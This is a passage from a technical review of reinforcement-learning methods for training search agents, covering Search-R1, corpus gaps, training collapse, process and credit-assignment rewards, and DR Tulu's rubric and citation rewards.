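| E5 with a fast, approximate index | 0.379 | Search a moderate number of times |
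| E5 with an exact index | 0.430 | Search a moderate number of times |

The approximate index sometimes misses the closest passages, and that alone cost 0.051.

Training did not need many questions. A 3B base model trained with PPO on 1,000 questions scored 0.373, and one trained on 10,000 scored 0.384. With 100 questions the score was 0.295, and with a single question the model did not learn to search.

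Jin and colleagues also tried the method on long answers, using word overlap (F1) as the reward. They trained on ASQA, a set of factual questions with long reference answers. The 7B model scored 0.504 with GRPO, compared with 0.437 for reinforcement learning without search. On ELI5, the source of most of WebGPT's questions, searching brought no gain (0.275 with search, 0.280 without).

### Rewards for questions the corpus could not answer

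A search engine can return only what is in its collection, and the standard 2018 copy of Wikipedia has large gaps. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue list the documents that support each answer. Zhao and colleagues looked for all of these documents in the standard copy and found 295,331 missing. Of the 9,000 training questions they had drawn from the three sets, 3,321 depended on at least one missing document.

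Some of these questions changed the model even though it could not find the evidence to answer them. GRPO gets a learning signal from a question only when its rollouts include both right and wrong answers. Search-R1's training produced at least one correct answer to 1,697 of the 3,321 questions. All eight rollouts were correct for 831 of those, which left 866 with a mixture that could change the model.

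Suppose the corpus lacks the page that gives Britney Spears's birthplace. The model identifies Curious as her fragrance and searches for her birthplace, but the search returns only irrelevant passages. In two of eight rollouts it answers McComb, Mississippi, which it learned in its original training, and in the other six it names the wrong town. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

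Every token in the two correct rollouts gets that +1.73, including the tokens of the useless query. Training therefore makes the model more likely to repeat the query, disregard the results and answer from memory. If the model correctly noted that the passages do not contain the answer and declined to guess, that rollout would get −0.58.

The 866 questions make up about 10% of the training set. Their share of the learning signal may have been larger, because many answerable questions also produce groups that are all right or all wrong. Some of the correct answers may not have been guesses, though, because a fact can appear on a page that the question set does not list. Zhao and colleagues say only that these rewards "may largely reflect" memory.

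To measure how much the missing documents hurt training, they added the documents to the corpus and trained again. Both models could search the completed corpus at test time. The model trained on the original corpus scored 43.7%, and the one trained on the completed corpus scored 49.5%. Training on the original corpus lowered the scores of three other training methods, which also give credit for single steps, by 2.1 to 5.4 points.

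Zhao and colleagues conclude that the corpus matters more than the choice of algorithm. Search-R1's loss of 5.8 points from gaps in the original corpus was larger than the 4.9-point difference between the best and worst of the four methods on the completed corpus, but the smallest loss was not. The gaps also hid differences between the methods. When training and testing both used the original corpus, all four scored within about one point of each other, and Search-R1 fell from first place to third.

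The researchers then removed the 3,321 questions and trained on the rest. The choice of training corpus now made almost no difference, with a gap of 0.3 points for Search-R1 and at most 1.0 for the others. This is good evidence that the missing documents had caused the loss.

These experiments suggest that training on the unanswerable questions lowered Search-R1's score. With the original corpus, Search-R1 scored 43.7% after training on all 9,000 questions and about 46% after training on only the 5,679 answerable ones. The remaining 3.5 points or so of improvement probably came from practice on the other questions once their documents were available.

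Missing documents also lower test scores directly. The model that scored 49.5% with the completed corpus scored 39.9% when tested with the original. Jin and colleagues tested on the same three question sets with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so their multi-hop scores for both RAG and Search-R1 are probably lower than they would have been with a complete corpus.

### Why training collapses

*Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) repeated Search-R1's training ten times and counted a run as collapsed when its score fell to nearly zero and did not recover. One run had collapsed by step 200, seven by step 500 and nine by step 1,000. Deng and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, and all four collapsed within 300 steps.

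They trace the problem to an effect called lazy likelihood displacement. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) introduced the term for cases in which training barely raises the probability of correct answers, or lowers it. This can happen even though GRPO gives those answers a positive advantage, because the same parameters produce right and wrong rollouts. Making a wrong rollout less likely can also make a similar right one less likely.

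Deng and colleagues identify two conditions that make this likely. The first is that correct and incorrect rollouts resemble each other. In search, an incorrect rollout often begins well and goes wrong later. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of incorrect rollouts retrieved the same documents as the first query in a correct one. GRPO penalises these good queries along with the rest of the incorrect rollout.

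The other condition is that the model gives the wrong rollout a low probability. For a token with probability $p$, the direct push on the token's score is proportional to $1-p$. At the same advantage, a token with probability 0.1 gets nine times the push of a token with probability 0.9, so wrong rollouts full of unlikely tokens can outweigh correct ones full of likely tokens. Retrieved passages make this worse because they differ from the text the model would write. The model's responses became less probable with each round of search.

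The collapse then accelerates. As correct rollouts become less likely, the model becomes less certain about every token, the pushes become stronger, and probabilities fall faster. In one run, the probability of correct rollouts stagnated and then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120. The reward was still rising during this period, so someone watching only the reward would not yet have noticed the problem. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded, and the reward fell.

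Deng and colleagues also measured the effect for each question. At different points in training, they applied a single GRPO update to the model and checked whether the correct rollouts for that question became more or less likely. Between steps 120 and 140, the correct rollouts became less likely for more than half of the questions. Response length and the share of valid searches had hardly changed, so longer rollouts or more frequent searching do not explain the collapse.

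Their remedy adds a penalty when an update lowers the total probability of a reasoning step, query or answer in a rollout whose advantage is zero or positive. The penalty applies only to the tokens that became less likely. A very weak penalty delayed the collapse only from about step 200 to step 220, but a full-strength one kept training stable. The 7B base model's average rose from 0.350 to 0.480, matching Search-R1's original result for a model twice the size. The 0.350 comes from the last checkpoint before collapse, so some of the gain may just come from more steps of useful training.

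*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) describes a similar decline using $\rho_t$, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. When this ratio falls sharply, clipping becomes more frequent and rewards drop. The paper's remedy, which also penalises the model for moving too far from the previous policy, scored 10.6 points higher than Search-R1. The two explanations are compatible, since a correct token that loses probability has a ratio below 1.

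Researchers have not settled on a single cause. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists numerical errors, unusual rollouts and sparse rewards among the other explanations. It also warns that Deng and colleagues' penalty may limit exploration. Deng and colleagues argue that earlier explanations do not account for PPO's greater stability.

*CIGPO* (2026) helps explain why a collapsed model does not recover. In its GRPO run on HotpotQA, badly formatted rollouts received a reward of −2. By step 200, every rollout was badly formatted and received this penalty, so there were no differences in reward for the model to learn from.

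Even runs that do not collapse can get worse with more training. Zhao and colleagues found that scores usually peaked in the first half of training and then declined, so a method's reported result depends partly on which checkpoint the researchers choose.

### From small models to present systems

Search-R1's scores are a poor guide to what current commercial search agents can do. Those agents use much larger models and search the live web, while the Search-R1 experiments mostly used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and an old copy of Wikipedia. The search engine alone can make a large difference. When Jin and colleagues gave a trained 7B model Google Search at test time, its score rose from 0.424 to 0.560 on Bamboogle and from 0.265 to 0.603 on a sample from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its score on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, hardly changed.

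Larger models also did better, but between 3 and 32 billion parameters, each increase in size raised the Bamboogle score by less than the one before. Jin and colleagues suggest that search reduces the advantage of storing more facts in the model.

Zhao and colleagues found that eight searches are almost always enough for the usual multi-hop questions, so experiments on these questions cannot measure much benefit from longer research. Raising the limit from 4 to 32 turns in both training and testing lowered Search-R1's score from 49.5% to 43.3%. Harder tests such as BrowseComp supply only questions, not a shared environment for comparing training methods. Commercial search was too expensive for Zhao and colleagues to repeat their roughly 100 runs on the live web, where missing pages may do more or less harm than they did in Wikipedia.

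## Should each search be rewarded, or only the final answer?

An outcome reward gives every search in a rollout the same reward. Suppose a model is asked which currency is used in the place where Billy Giles died. It learns from its first search that he died in Belfast, but its next two searches turn up nothing useful, and it wrongly answers "euro", so the reward is 0. If two of the other four rollouts in its GRPO group succeed, every token in this one gets an advantage of −0.82, including the tokens of the query that found Belfast. If all five rollouts fail, that query has no effect on training.

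Cases like this are common. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked which steps in a search agent's rollouts on the live web first found evidence for the answer. In correct rollouts, 83.5% of steps found none, while 7.0% of steps in incorrect rollouts found some. The evidence mattered, since the agent was right 18.0% of the time when it found none and 69.1% of the time when it had confirmed how the facts were connected.

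The hard part of designing a process reward is deciding automatically what makes a search good.

### Rewarding what a search adds

One option is to compare the results with documents already known to be useful. *StepSearch* (2025) uses MuSiQue, which splits each question into sub-questions and lists the document that answers each one. The reward for search $t$ is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(c_i^t - m_i^{t-1},\, 0\big) - P_t$$

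Here $c_i^t$ measures how closely the best passage from this search matches the $i$-th of the $n$ listed documents, and $m_i^{t-1}$ is the best match from earlier searches. The penalty $P_t$ is the share of this search's passages that the model had already retrieved.

Suppose a question has two listed documents, and the first search matches them at 0.8 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.45. Repeating the query would add nothing and earn −1. A different query that raises the second match from 0.1 to 0.7 would gain 0.30. But if one of the three passages it returns is a repeat, the penalty of 0.33 would leave this useful search with a reward of −0.03.

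StepSearch also compares the model's queries with reference queries that GPT-4o wrote for each sub-question, and adds a bonus for similar wording to the final reward. On four multi-hop question sets, the 3B base model averaged 0.18 exact match when trained with PPO and a reward for the answer alone, and 0.29 with StepSearch's rewards. The 7B base model improved less, from 0.32 to 0.36. For the 3B model, the gain term alone produced the whole improvement, while the repetition penalty alone did very little. The same 3B model benefited most from a simple format reward in Jin and colleagues' follow-up study, so it may benefit from almost any extra guidance.

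Most question sets do not list the documents a model needs. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, therefore let the model being trained score its own searches. After each search, their method (IGPO) measures the probability that the model would now write the correct answer $a^*$. The reward is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

$$r_t = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h_{t-1})$$

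where $h_t$ is the rollout up to and including the results of search $t$. The final step earns the F1 score of the answer, or a fixed penalty if the format is invalid. IGPO standardises the search rewards and the answer rewards separately within the group. The advantage of each step is its own standardised reward plus those of all later steps, which a discount factor can shrink.

The table applies this to the failed rollout about Billy Giles, with invented probabilities. It assumes that search rewards in the group average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that there is no discount.

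| Step | Probability of "pound sterling" afterwards | Reward | IGPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 0.05 | | | |
| Query that finds Belfast | 0.40 | 2.08 | +0.66 | −0.82 |
| Useless query | 0.40 | 0 | −1.57 | −0.82 |
| Useless query | 0.40 | 0 | −1.19 | −0.82 |
| Answer "euro" | | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

The first query multiplies the probability by eight, which raises the log probability by $\log 8$, or about 2.08. Its standardised reward of 2.22 outweighs the negative values of the later steps, so training makes the query more likely even though the rollout failed. The model can also learn when every answer in a group is wrong, because the search rewards still differ.

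Before standardisation, a rollout's search rewards always add up to the log of the ratio of the last probability to the first, so spreading one discovery over several searches doesn't increase the total. However, the rewards are only as reliable as the model's probabilities, which change during training. *CIGPO* measures the same gain with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure stays the same throughout training.

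### Comparing rollouts from the same starting point

Another approach asks whether an action turned out better than the alternatives available at that moment. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which looks for points where several rollouts are in the same state and compares what each did next. Its advantage has two parts:

$$\hat A_t = \hat A^{\text{rollout}} + \omega\,\frac{r_t - \mathrm{mean}_s}{\mathrm{std}_s}$$

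The first part is the ordinary GRPO advantage. The second part, weighted by $\omega$, compares the return $r_t$ of an action with the returns of other actions taken from the matching state $s$. The return is the final reward, discounted for each step between the action and the end.

Suppose three rollouts have just retrieved the fact that Giles died in Belfast. One answers correctly after one more search, another answers correctly after three more, and the third fails. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the returns are 0.9, 0.73 and 0, and the standardised values are +0.91, +0.48 and −1.39. GiGPO therefore rewards the shorter of the two correct routes more.

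This depends on rollouts passing through the same states. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, over 65% of states recurred in different rollouts. Search results vary much more, so the version for search agents matches states with similar text, not just identical text.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces Tree-GRPO, which deliberately creates matching states by generating new continuations from selected points in existing rollouts, forming a tree. Each complete branch gets the sum of two GRPO-style advantages, one relative to the other branches of its tree and one relative to all branches for the question.

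If four branches continue from the query that found Belfast and two of them succeed, the comparison within the tree gives +1 to each success and −1 to each failure. These values distinguish the good continuations from the bad ones, but they cancel out for the shared query, which gets its credit from the comparison with other trees. The method also saves tokens and searches, because the model generates the shared part only once. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) adds IGPO's signal to choose where to branch.

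### The outcome reward held its own

The papers that introduce these methods report gains over Search-R1, but they use different questions, documents and prompts. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues rebuilt GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO in the same code as Search-R1, using GRPO for all of them. They left out StepSearch because it relies on a stronger model for annotations. They trained every method on the same 9,000 multi-hop questions, let the model search up to four times, and used a Wikipedia corpus to which they had added the missing documents.

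They tested three models and two ways of writing a search. The native format is the one Qwen's developers use for tool calls, and the other consists of Search-R1's tags. The scores are average exact match, in percent, on five question sets:

| Model and search format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | 45.20 | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
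| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 tags | 42.40 | 45.44 | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 tags | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Search-R1 tags | 45.52 | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

Search-R1's plain outcome reward had the highest average in three of the five settings and the lowest in one. Across all five, Search-R1 and GiGPO both average 44.4, Tree-GRPO 42.6 and IGPO 38.7. The more complex methods brought no reliable benefit over the outcome reward, though the results do not show that it is better than GiGPO's finer-grained credit assignment.

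Small changes to training can matter more than the choice of method. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Search-R1's tags, Tree-GRPO scored highest at a batch size of 32. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the batch size, Search-R1's score rose to 44.93, the highest, and Tree-GRPO's fell to 38.25, the lowest. They also had to use different learning rates for different methods to prevent collapse, so even this comparison is not perfectly matched.

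Larger batches hurt all four methods with Qwen3-8B, because later updates in a batch train on rollouts from an outdated version of the policy. When the batch grew from 32 to 512 questions, Search-R1 lost 6.4 points, GiGPO 8.5 and IGPO 9.4. Tree-GRPO lost only 1.9, but it started from a lower score.

IGPO's results varied the most. It nearly matched Search-R1 on Qwen3-8B but scored only 29.70 on the base model, which Zhao and colleagues think is because the base model is poor at using information in its input. If a search finds the evidence but the model's probability for the right answer hardly changes, IGPO gives that search almost no reward, and random changes in probability add noise to the training signal.

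### Did training improve the queries?

A model can score higher without searching better, so Zhao and colleagues tested the queries separately. They gave the four trained Qwen3-8B models 2,000 new questions whose supporting documents were known. At each step of a rollout, they showed the untrained model the same search history and asked it to write the next query. They compared how many supporting documents the two queries found (recall) and how many of the results repeated earlier ones (overlap).

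| | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 63.98 | 63.50 | 66.08 | 59.50 |
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall, trained | 37.23 | 49.58 | 43.09 | 39.76 |
| Recall, untrained | 41.73 | 40.00 | 43.62 | 42.55 |
| Overlap, trained | 4.20 | 10.48 | 40.15 | 26.51 |
| Overlap, untrained | 7.87 | 7.64 | 36.02 | 8.66 |

The untrained model's figures differ between columns because each trained model produced a different search history.

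Recall fell under three of the four methods, though only slightly for IGPO. Search-R1's training lowered recall by 4.5 points compared with the untrained model, while GiGPO's raised it by almost 10. Search-R1 was also the only method that reduced overlap, which may explain part of its lower recall, because a query that retrieves the same documents again can score well on recall without adding anything.

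Models that wrote weaker or more repetitive queries tended to search more often. IGPO's model had the highest exact-match score on these questions, using three searches per question, although about 40% of its results were repeats.

Zhao and colleagues attribute these habits to how each method assigns credit. GiGPO discounts the final reward, so actions near the end of a rollout earn more, and a model can raise its return by finishing sooner. This explanation fits the main comparison well, where GiGPO's models searched less often than Search-R1's in all five settings.

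IGPO rewards each search separately for its information gain, the change it makes to the probability of the right answer. When the final answer is wrong and the outcome reward is close to zero, information gain dominates the update and can encourage the model to keep searching. Standardising rewards within a group could add to this effect. If the group's searches lower the probability of the right answer on average, a search that leaves it unchanged scores above average, so training reinforces it.

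However, IGPO's models searched more than Search-R1's only with the native format. With Search-R1's tags, they searched slightly less, and the base model averaged exactly one search per question. Rewarding information gain does not always lead to more searching, perhaps because the reward depends heavily on what the model can do with the results.

Tree-GRPO compares branches without rewarding each search or reducing the reward for longer trajectories, and its models showed no consistent tendency toward more or fewer searches. Search-R1 relies on the outcome reward to shape how many searches a model makes.

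### A larger search budget did not help

Credit assignment should matter more in longer rollouts, where a single reward covers more decisions. Zhao and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen3-8B with limits of 8, 16 and 32 searches. The table compares the limits of 8 and 32, each used in both training and testing.

| | Score, limit of 4 | Score, limit of 32 | Searches used, limit of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
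| Search-R1 | 49.49 | 43.25 | 5.40 |
| GiGPO | 47.23 | 42.29 | 1.41 |
| IGPO | 49.12 | 44.89 | 2.16 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.63 | 44.29 | 2.54 |

The process rewards did not help the models use the higher limit to give better answers. GiGPO's model hardly used the extra searches. Search-R1's model searched the most and came to depend on the higher limit. After training with a limit of 32, its score dropped to 22.12 when tested with a limit of 4, while GiGPO's stayed at about 43. Raising the limit only at test time improved scores by at most about half a point.

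The test says little about tasks that need dozens of searches. For those, the evidence comes from later work on harder benchmarks.

### Giving credit to the query that found the evidence

Jin and colleagues found in 2025 that a small bonus for retrieving the correct answer did not help. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined whether the problem was the reward signal itself or how it was used in training. They generated 14,000 questions from linked facts in Wikipedia and recorded the sub-questions and supporting passages for each. They built the questions from passages in the search corpus, so missing documents cannot have distorted the rewards.

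Their main signal, coverage, is the share $\phi$ of sub-questions for which the model has retrieved all the supporting passages. A search earns credit only if it raises coverage above its previous maximum:

$$e_t = \max\big(0,\ \phi_t - \max_{u<t}\phi_u\big)$$

They tried two ways of using this credit. One added a quarter of the total to the reward for the whole rollout, so every token shared it. The other compared each search's credit with that of the search at the same position in other rollouts for the same question, and used the result to change the advantage of only that search's query tokens.

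Qwen3-4B, trained with a reward for the final answer alone, had an average F1 score of 51.25 on seven question sets. Adding coverage to the reward for the whole rollout raised the average to 52.64, and assigning the coverage credit to the queries instead raised it to 54.34. On multi-hop questions, assigning credit to the queries raised the score by 4.81 points.

Huang and colleagues tested whether retrieval credit had to go to the right queries by shuffling it among rollouts for the same question. The score fell to 52.22, about a point above training without any retrieval credit, so roughly two thirds of the gain depended on matching credit to the search that earned it. They lost most of the benefit when they used the credit only in groups whose answers all had the same score, so it did not help mainly by filling in for missing outcome signals.

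A stricter signal was not always better. One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. In one search, the model found the monarch and the father's dynasty, but no passage stating that the two men were father and son. Simple coverage gives this search two thirds of the credit. A stricter version, which counts a link only if all earlier links have been found, gives it one third. The stricter version scored 52.96 when the credit went to the queries, below the 54.34 for simple coverage.

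The training improved what the model found more than how well it used that information. On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0% with almost the same number of searches. At a given level of coverage, the model did not consistently answer better than before.

Xu and colleagues give credit to searches on the live web. For each training question, they have a graph of the hidden facts and the relations between them. After a rollout, GPT-5.1 checks which of the documents cited in the answer support those facts, and the software gives credit to the step that first brought up each document. The credit $c$ then adjusts the ordinary GRPO advantage:

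$$A' = A\,\big(1 + \mathrm{sign}(A)\, c\big), \qquad 0 \le c \le 0.10$$

In a successful rollout, the advantage of a step with credit 0.06 rises from +1.22 to +1.29. In a failed one, it rises from −0.82 to −0.77. The adjustment never changes the sign, so the query that found Belfast would still become less likely, though a little more slowly. If every rollout in a group has the same reward, all the advantages stay at zero.

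STAMP nevertheless beat GRPO on three benchmarks of hard web searches. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the score rose from 18.9% to 20.9% on BrowseComp, from 30.8% to 36.3% on its Chinese counterpart, and from 70% to 73% on xbench-DS. The gains were smaller when the basic reward already gave credit for finding the hidden facts.

These results depend heavily on the settings. Raising the cap on $c$ from 0.10 to 0.15 pushed all three scores below those of ordinary GRPO. Reducing the credit for each fact from 0.03 to 0.01 did the same. This is odd because a weaker adjustment should bring the results closer to GRPO's. Random variation between runs may account for much of a two-point gain.

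### Estimating the value of facts and states

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) tries to learn which evidence matters from the outcomes alone. Its system, FactAgent, has to write down the facts it finds after a search. The software groups facts with the same meaning and estimates how often rollouts that contain a fact succeed:

$$V = \frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - \bar R$$

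Here $N$ is the number of rollouts that contain the fact, $S$ is how many of those succeeded, and $\bar R$ is the success rate of the whole group. If three of five rollouts contain the fact that Giles died in Belfast, and those three include the group's only two successes, the fact's value is $2.5/4 - 0.4$, or about +0.23. The step that adds the fact receives a reward based on this value, and the search that found it receives a fifth of that reward.

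The added constants prevent one lucky rollout from making a fact look perfect. But when every rollout fails, they also give every fact a positive value, which is highest for facts that appear only once. The model could then earn credit for noting something rare and irrelevant.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FactAgent scored 51.2% on seven question sets, compared with 48.0% for the best rival method. Without the process reward it scored 40.5%, below the 43.2% the paper reports for Search-R1. So some of the process reward's apparent benefit may come from compensating for a design that is hard to train with outcome rewards alone. The tests also used the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, which has missing documents.

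KnowGPO returns to GiGPO's idea of comparing matched states, but defines a state by what the model has learned. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowGPO*, break each question into facts that the model must establish. A language model checks after every step which of them the rollout has now confirmed. Two steps belong to the same group if they start from the same confirmed facts, even if the searches and pages were completely different. The reward for a step is the number of facts it adds, which KnowGPO standardises within the group and combines with the outcome advantage:

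$$A = 0.7\,A^{\text{outcome}} + 0.3\,A^{\text{step}}$$

If two rollouts both contain the fact that Giles died in Belfast, KnowGPO can compare their next queries directly. A query that establishes Belfast's currency gets a positive step advantage, and a query that adds nothing gets a negative step advantage. The number of searches that follow does not affect either value.

To test GiGPO's way of matching, Chen and colleagues collected 55,571 steps from deep search rollouts. When they matched states by the similarity of the retrieved text, 79.4% of groups contained only one step, so those steps had nothing to be compared with. When they matched by confirmed facts instead, only 19.0% of groups contained a single step. Matching by text could also group steps from rollouts that had made very different progress. In one pair of steps with nearly identical results, one rollout had confirmed none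 of the 12 required facts and the other had confirmed 8.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with four methods from the same starting checkpoint and on the same data:

| Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | IGPO | KnowGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbench-2505 | 46.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Xbench-2510 | 34.0 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 32.9 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 38.8 |
| GAIA | 35.0 | 35.0 | 37.9 | 40.2 |

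KnowGPO came first on all four benchmarks. Its score on BrowseComp-ZH fell to 32.8 when the researchers kept its groups but replaced its step reward with GiGPO's discounted return. This drop supports the view that discounting, as well as poor matching, limits GiGPO on long searches.

KnowGPO also made fewer searches than GRPO on questions that only KnowGPO solved, averaging 9.8 compared with 11.6. On questions that only GRPO solved, KnowGPO made more, averaging 10.4 compared with 9.5.

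### How far the newer methods answer the criticism

Huang and colleagues offer the most direct reply. They used the same kind of questions as Zhao and colleagues and a corpus that contained the evidence, and they changed only the credit between training runs. Giving retrieval credit to the queries gained about three points over rewarding only the answer, and shuffling that credit among searches removed about two of those points. Differences in set-up cannot easily explain these results. But they tested only one small model, and they used results on the seven question sets to make development decisions, which may have inflated the gains.

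STAMP and KnowGPO were tested under quite different conditions. Their agents search the live web, often ten or more times per question in KnowGPO's case, so a single outcome reward applies to far more steps. The two methods may help on such tasks even if process rewards add little to rollouts with two searches.

The newer methods also use more information. GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO require only the final answer, while Huang and colleagues' method, STAMP and KnowGPO also require the facts that lead to it. STAMP and KnowGPO need a strong language model to check the evidence as well, and KnowGPO needs at least one successful rollout for every training question. The gains from these last three methods show that detailed knowledge of the evidence can improve training, but not that a better formula could produce the same benefit from the answer alone. FactAgent attempts to do this with only the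 answer, but its comparison with Search-R1 doesn't isolate the effect of the reward because the agent's memory and actions also change.

The older methods, IGPO and GiGPO, also did little better than GRPO in the KnowGPO experiments. Averaged over the four benchmarks, GRPO scored 37.0, IGPO 37.5, GiGPO 37.8 and KnowGPO 40.8. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that GiGPO and IGPO don't reliably beat an outcome reward, even on harder tasks.

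KnowGPO's lead is less certain than the table suggests. In one test, Chen and colleagues set the weight of the step advantage to zero, which by their formula should leave ordinary GRPO. That model scored 28.0 on Xbench-2510, six points below the GRPO model. If two versions of the same method can differ by that much, KnowGPO's two-point lead on that benchmark could easily be chance.

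## How are long answers from the live web rewarded?

Exact match cannot grade long answers. The WebGPT user who wanted to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts needed several paragraphs, and many different answers could have been good. Measuring word overlap with a single reference answer is not much better.

Training on short answers does not teach a model to write long ones either. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model on four sets of questions that need long answers, and it averaged 14.9 out of 100. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model given ten search results with each question, averaged 36.5. The two systems started from different base models, so training does not explain the whole gap.

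Developers therefore returned to having a model judge the answers. They usually give a general-purpose language model a list of written criteria, called a rubric, and have it check the answer against each one, rather than training a reward model on human comparisons. The resulting score is called a rubric reward.

### Criteria that change during training

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter research agent from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions. It started as Qwen3-8B and learned to imitate about 16,000 research sessions, most of them by GPT-5. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions that need long answers. During this second stage, the model could search Google, open web pages and search the text of scientific papers, with at most ten tool calls per question.

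The rubric for a question develops as follows:

1. Before training, software searches for the question and passes the results to a language model, which writes the first criteria. These stay in use throughout. (About 4,000 of the questions came with criteria already written.)
2. At each training step, DR Tulu writes eight answers to the question. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the search results behind them and the current criteria, and writes up to five new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse ones.
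3. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.
4. The software deletes any added criterion on which all eight answers got the same score. Of the rest, it keeps the five whose scores vary most.

Some of the new criteria describe strengths, such as a relevant fact that one of the searches turned up. Others describe faults and have negative weights. The score of an answer $y$ to question $x$ is

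$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $J_k$ is the judge's score on it. As an invented example, suppose the rubric for the crows question gives 2 points for recommending food at the same time every day and 1 point for warning that crows may never bring anything. It subtracts 1 point for copying long passages from a website. An answer that meets the first criterion, half meets the second and copies from a website scores (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3, or 0.5. Without the copying it would score 0.83.

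The fourth step follows from how GRPO works. If all eight answers satisfy a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes this amount when it subtracts the group average. Using a judge to check that criterion would therefore be a waste.

Changing the criteria lets the reward respond to unexpected behaviour. In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. The only initial criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers turned into Python code, but the evolving rubric soon included criteria against irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer.

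Searching before writing the criteria also makes them more specific. An answer can satisfy "discusses benchmarks" by mentioning the topic, but satisfying "names benchmarks A and B" requires knowing which benchmarks to name. When a language model wrote criteria from memory, 22% made such specific claims, compared with 56% when it had search results. In a short comparison of 500 training steps with fixed rubrics, the trained model's average score rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on search, to 55.6 with criteria from memory, and to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions.

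### What DR Tulu gained

The four test sets cover scientific literature (ScholarQA), health (HealthBench), academic research questions (ResearchQA) and general topics (DeepResearchBench).

| System | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after supervised training | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
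| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI deep research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

Supervised training added 22.0 points to the average, and reinforcement learning added another 11.7. The comparison with other systems depends heavily on ScholarQA, where citations count for much of the score and Tongyi DeepResearch provides none. On the other three sets, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8, and OpenAI's agent is 2 points ahead of DR Tulu.

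The evolving criteria account for only a small part of the gain. Training with just the initial, search-based criteria lowered results by at most 2 points, although the gap was still widening when the comparison ended. The gain also does not seem to depend on a powerful judge. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, to write and apply the criteria, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

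A run that skipped supervised training reached a higher training reward than the normal run but did much worse on the tests. Shao and colleagues suggest that when all the answers in a group are poor, the judge may choose between them based on superficial features.

### Tracing claims to sources

DR Tulu marks each claim in its answer with the identifiers of the search snippets that support it. A separate citation reward checks these links. For each claim, a judge decides whether the cited text supports it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), which gives a recall score $r$. It also decides whether the text is relevant (1 or 0), which gives a precision score $p$. A claim that needs a citation but has none gets $r = 0$, a rule that *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also uses. The software combines the two scores for each claim into $F_1 = 2rp/(r+p)$ and averages over all claims:

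$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

$R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of cited identifiers that exist. Suppose an answer has one fully supported claim, one partly supported claim, one claim that lacks a necessary citation, and one introductory sentence that needs none. Their scores are 1, 0.67, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. If all the identifiers exist, the reward is 0.80.

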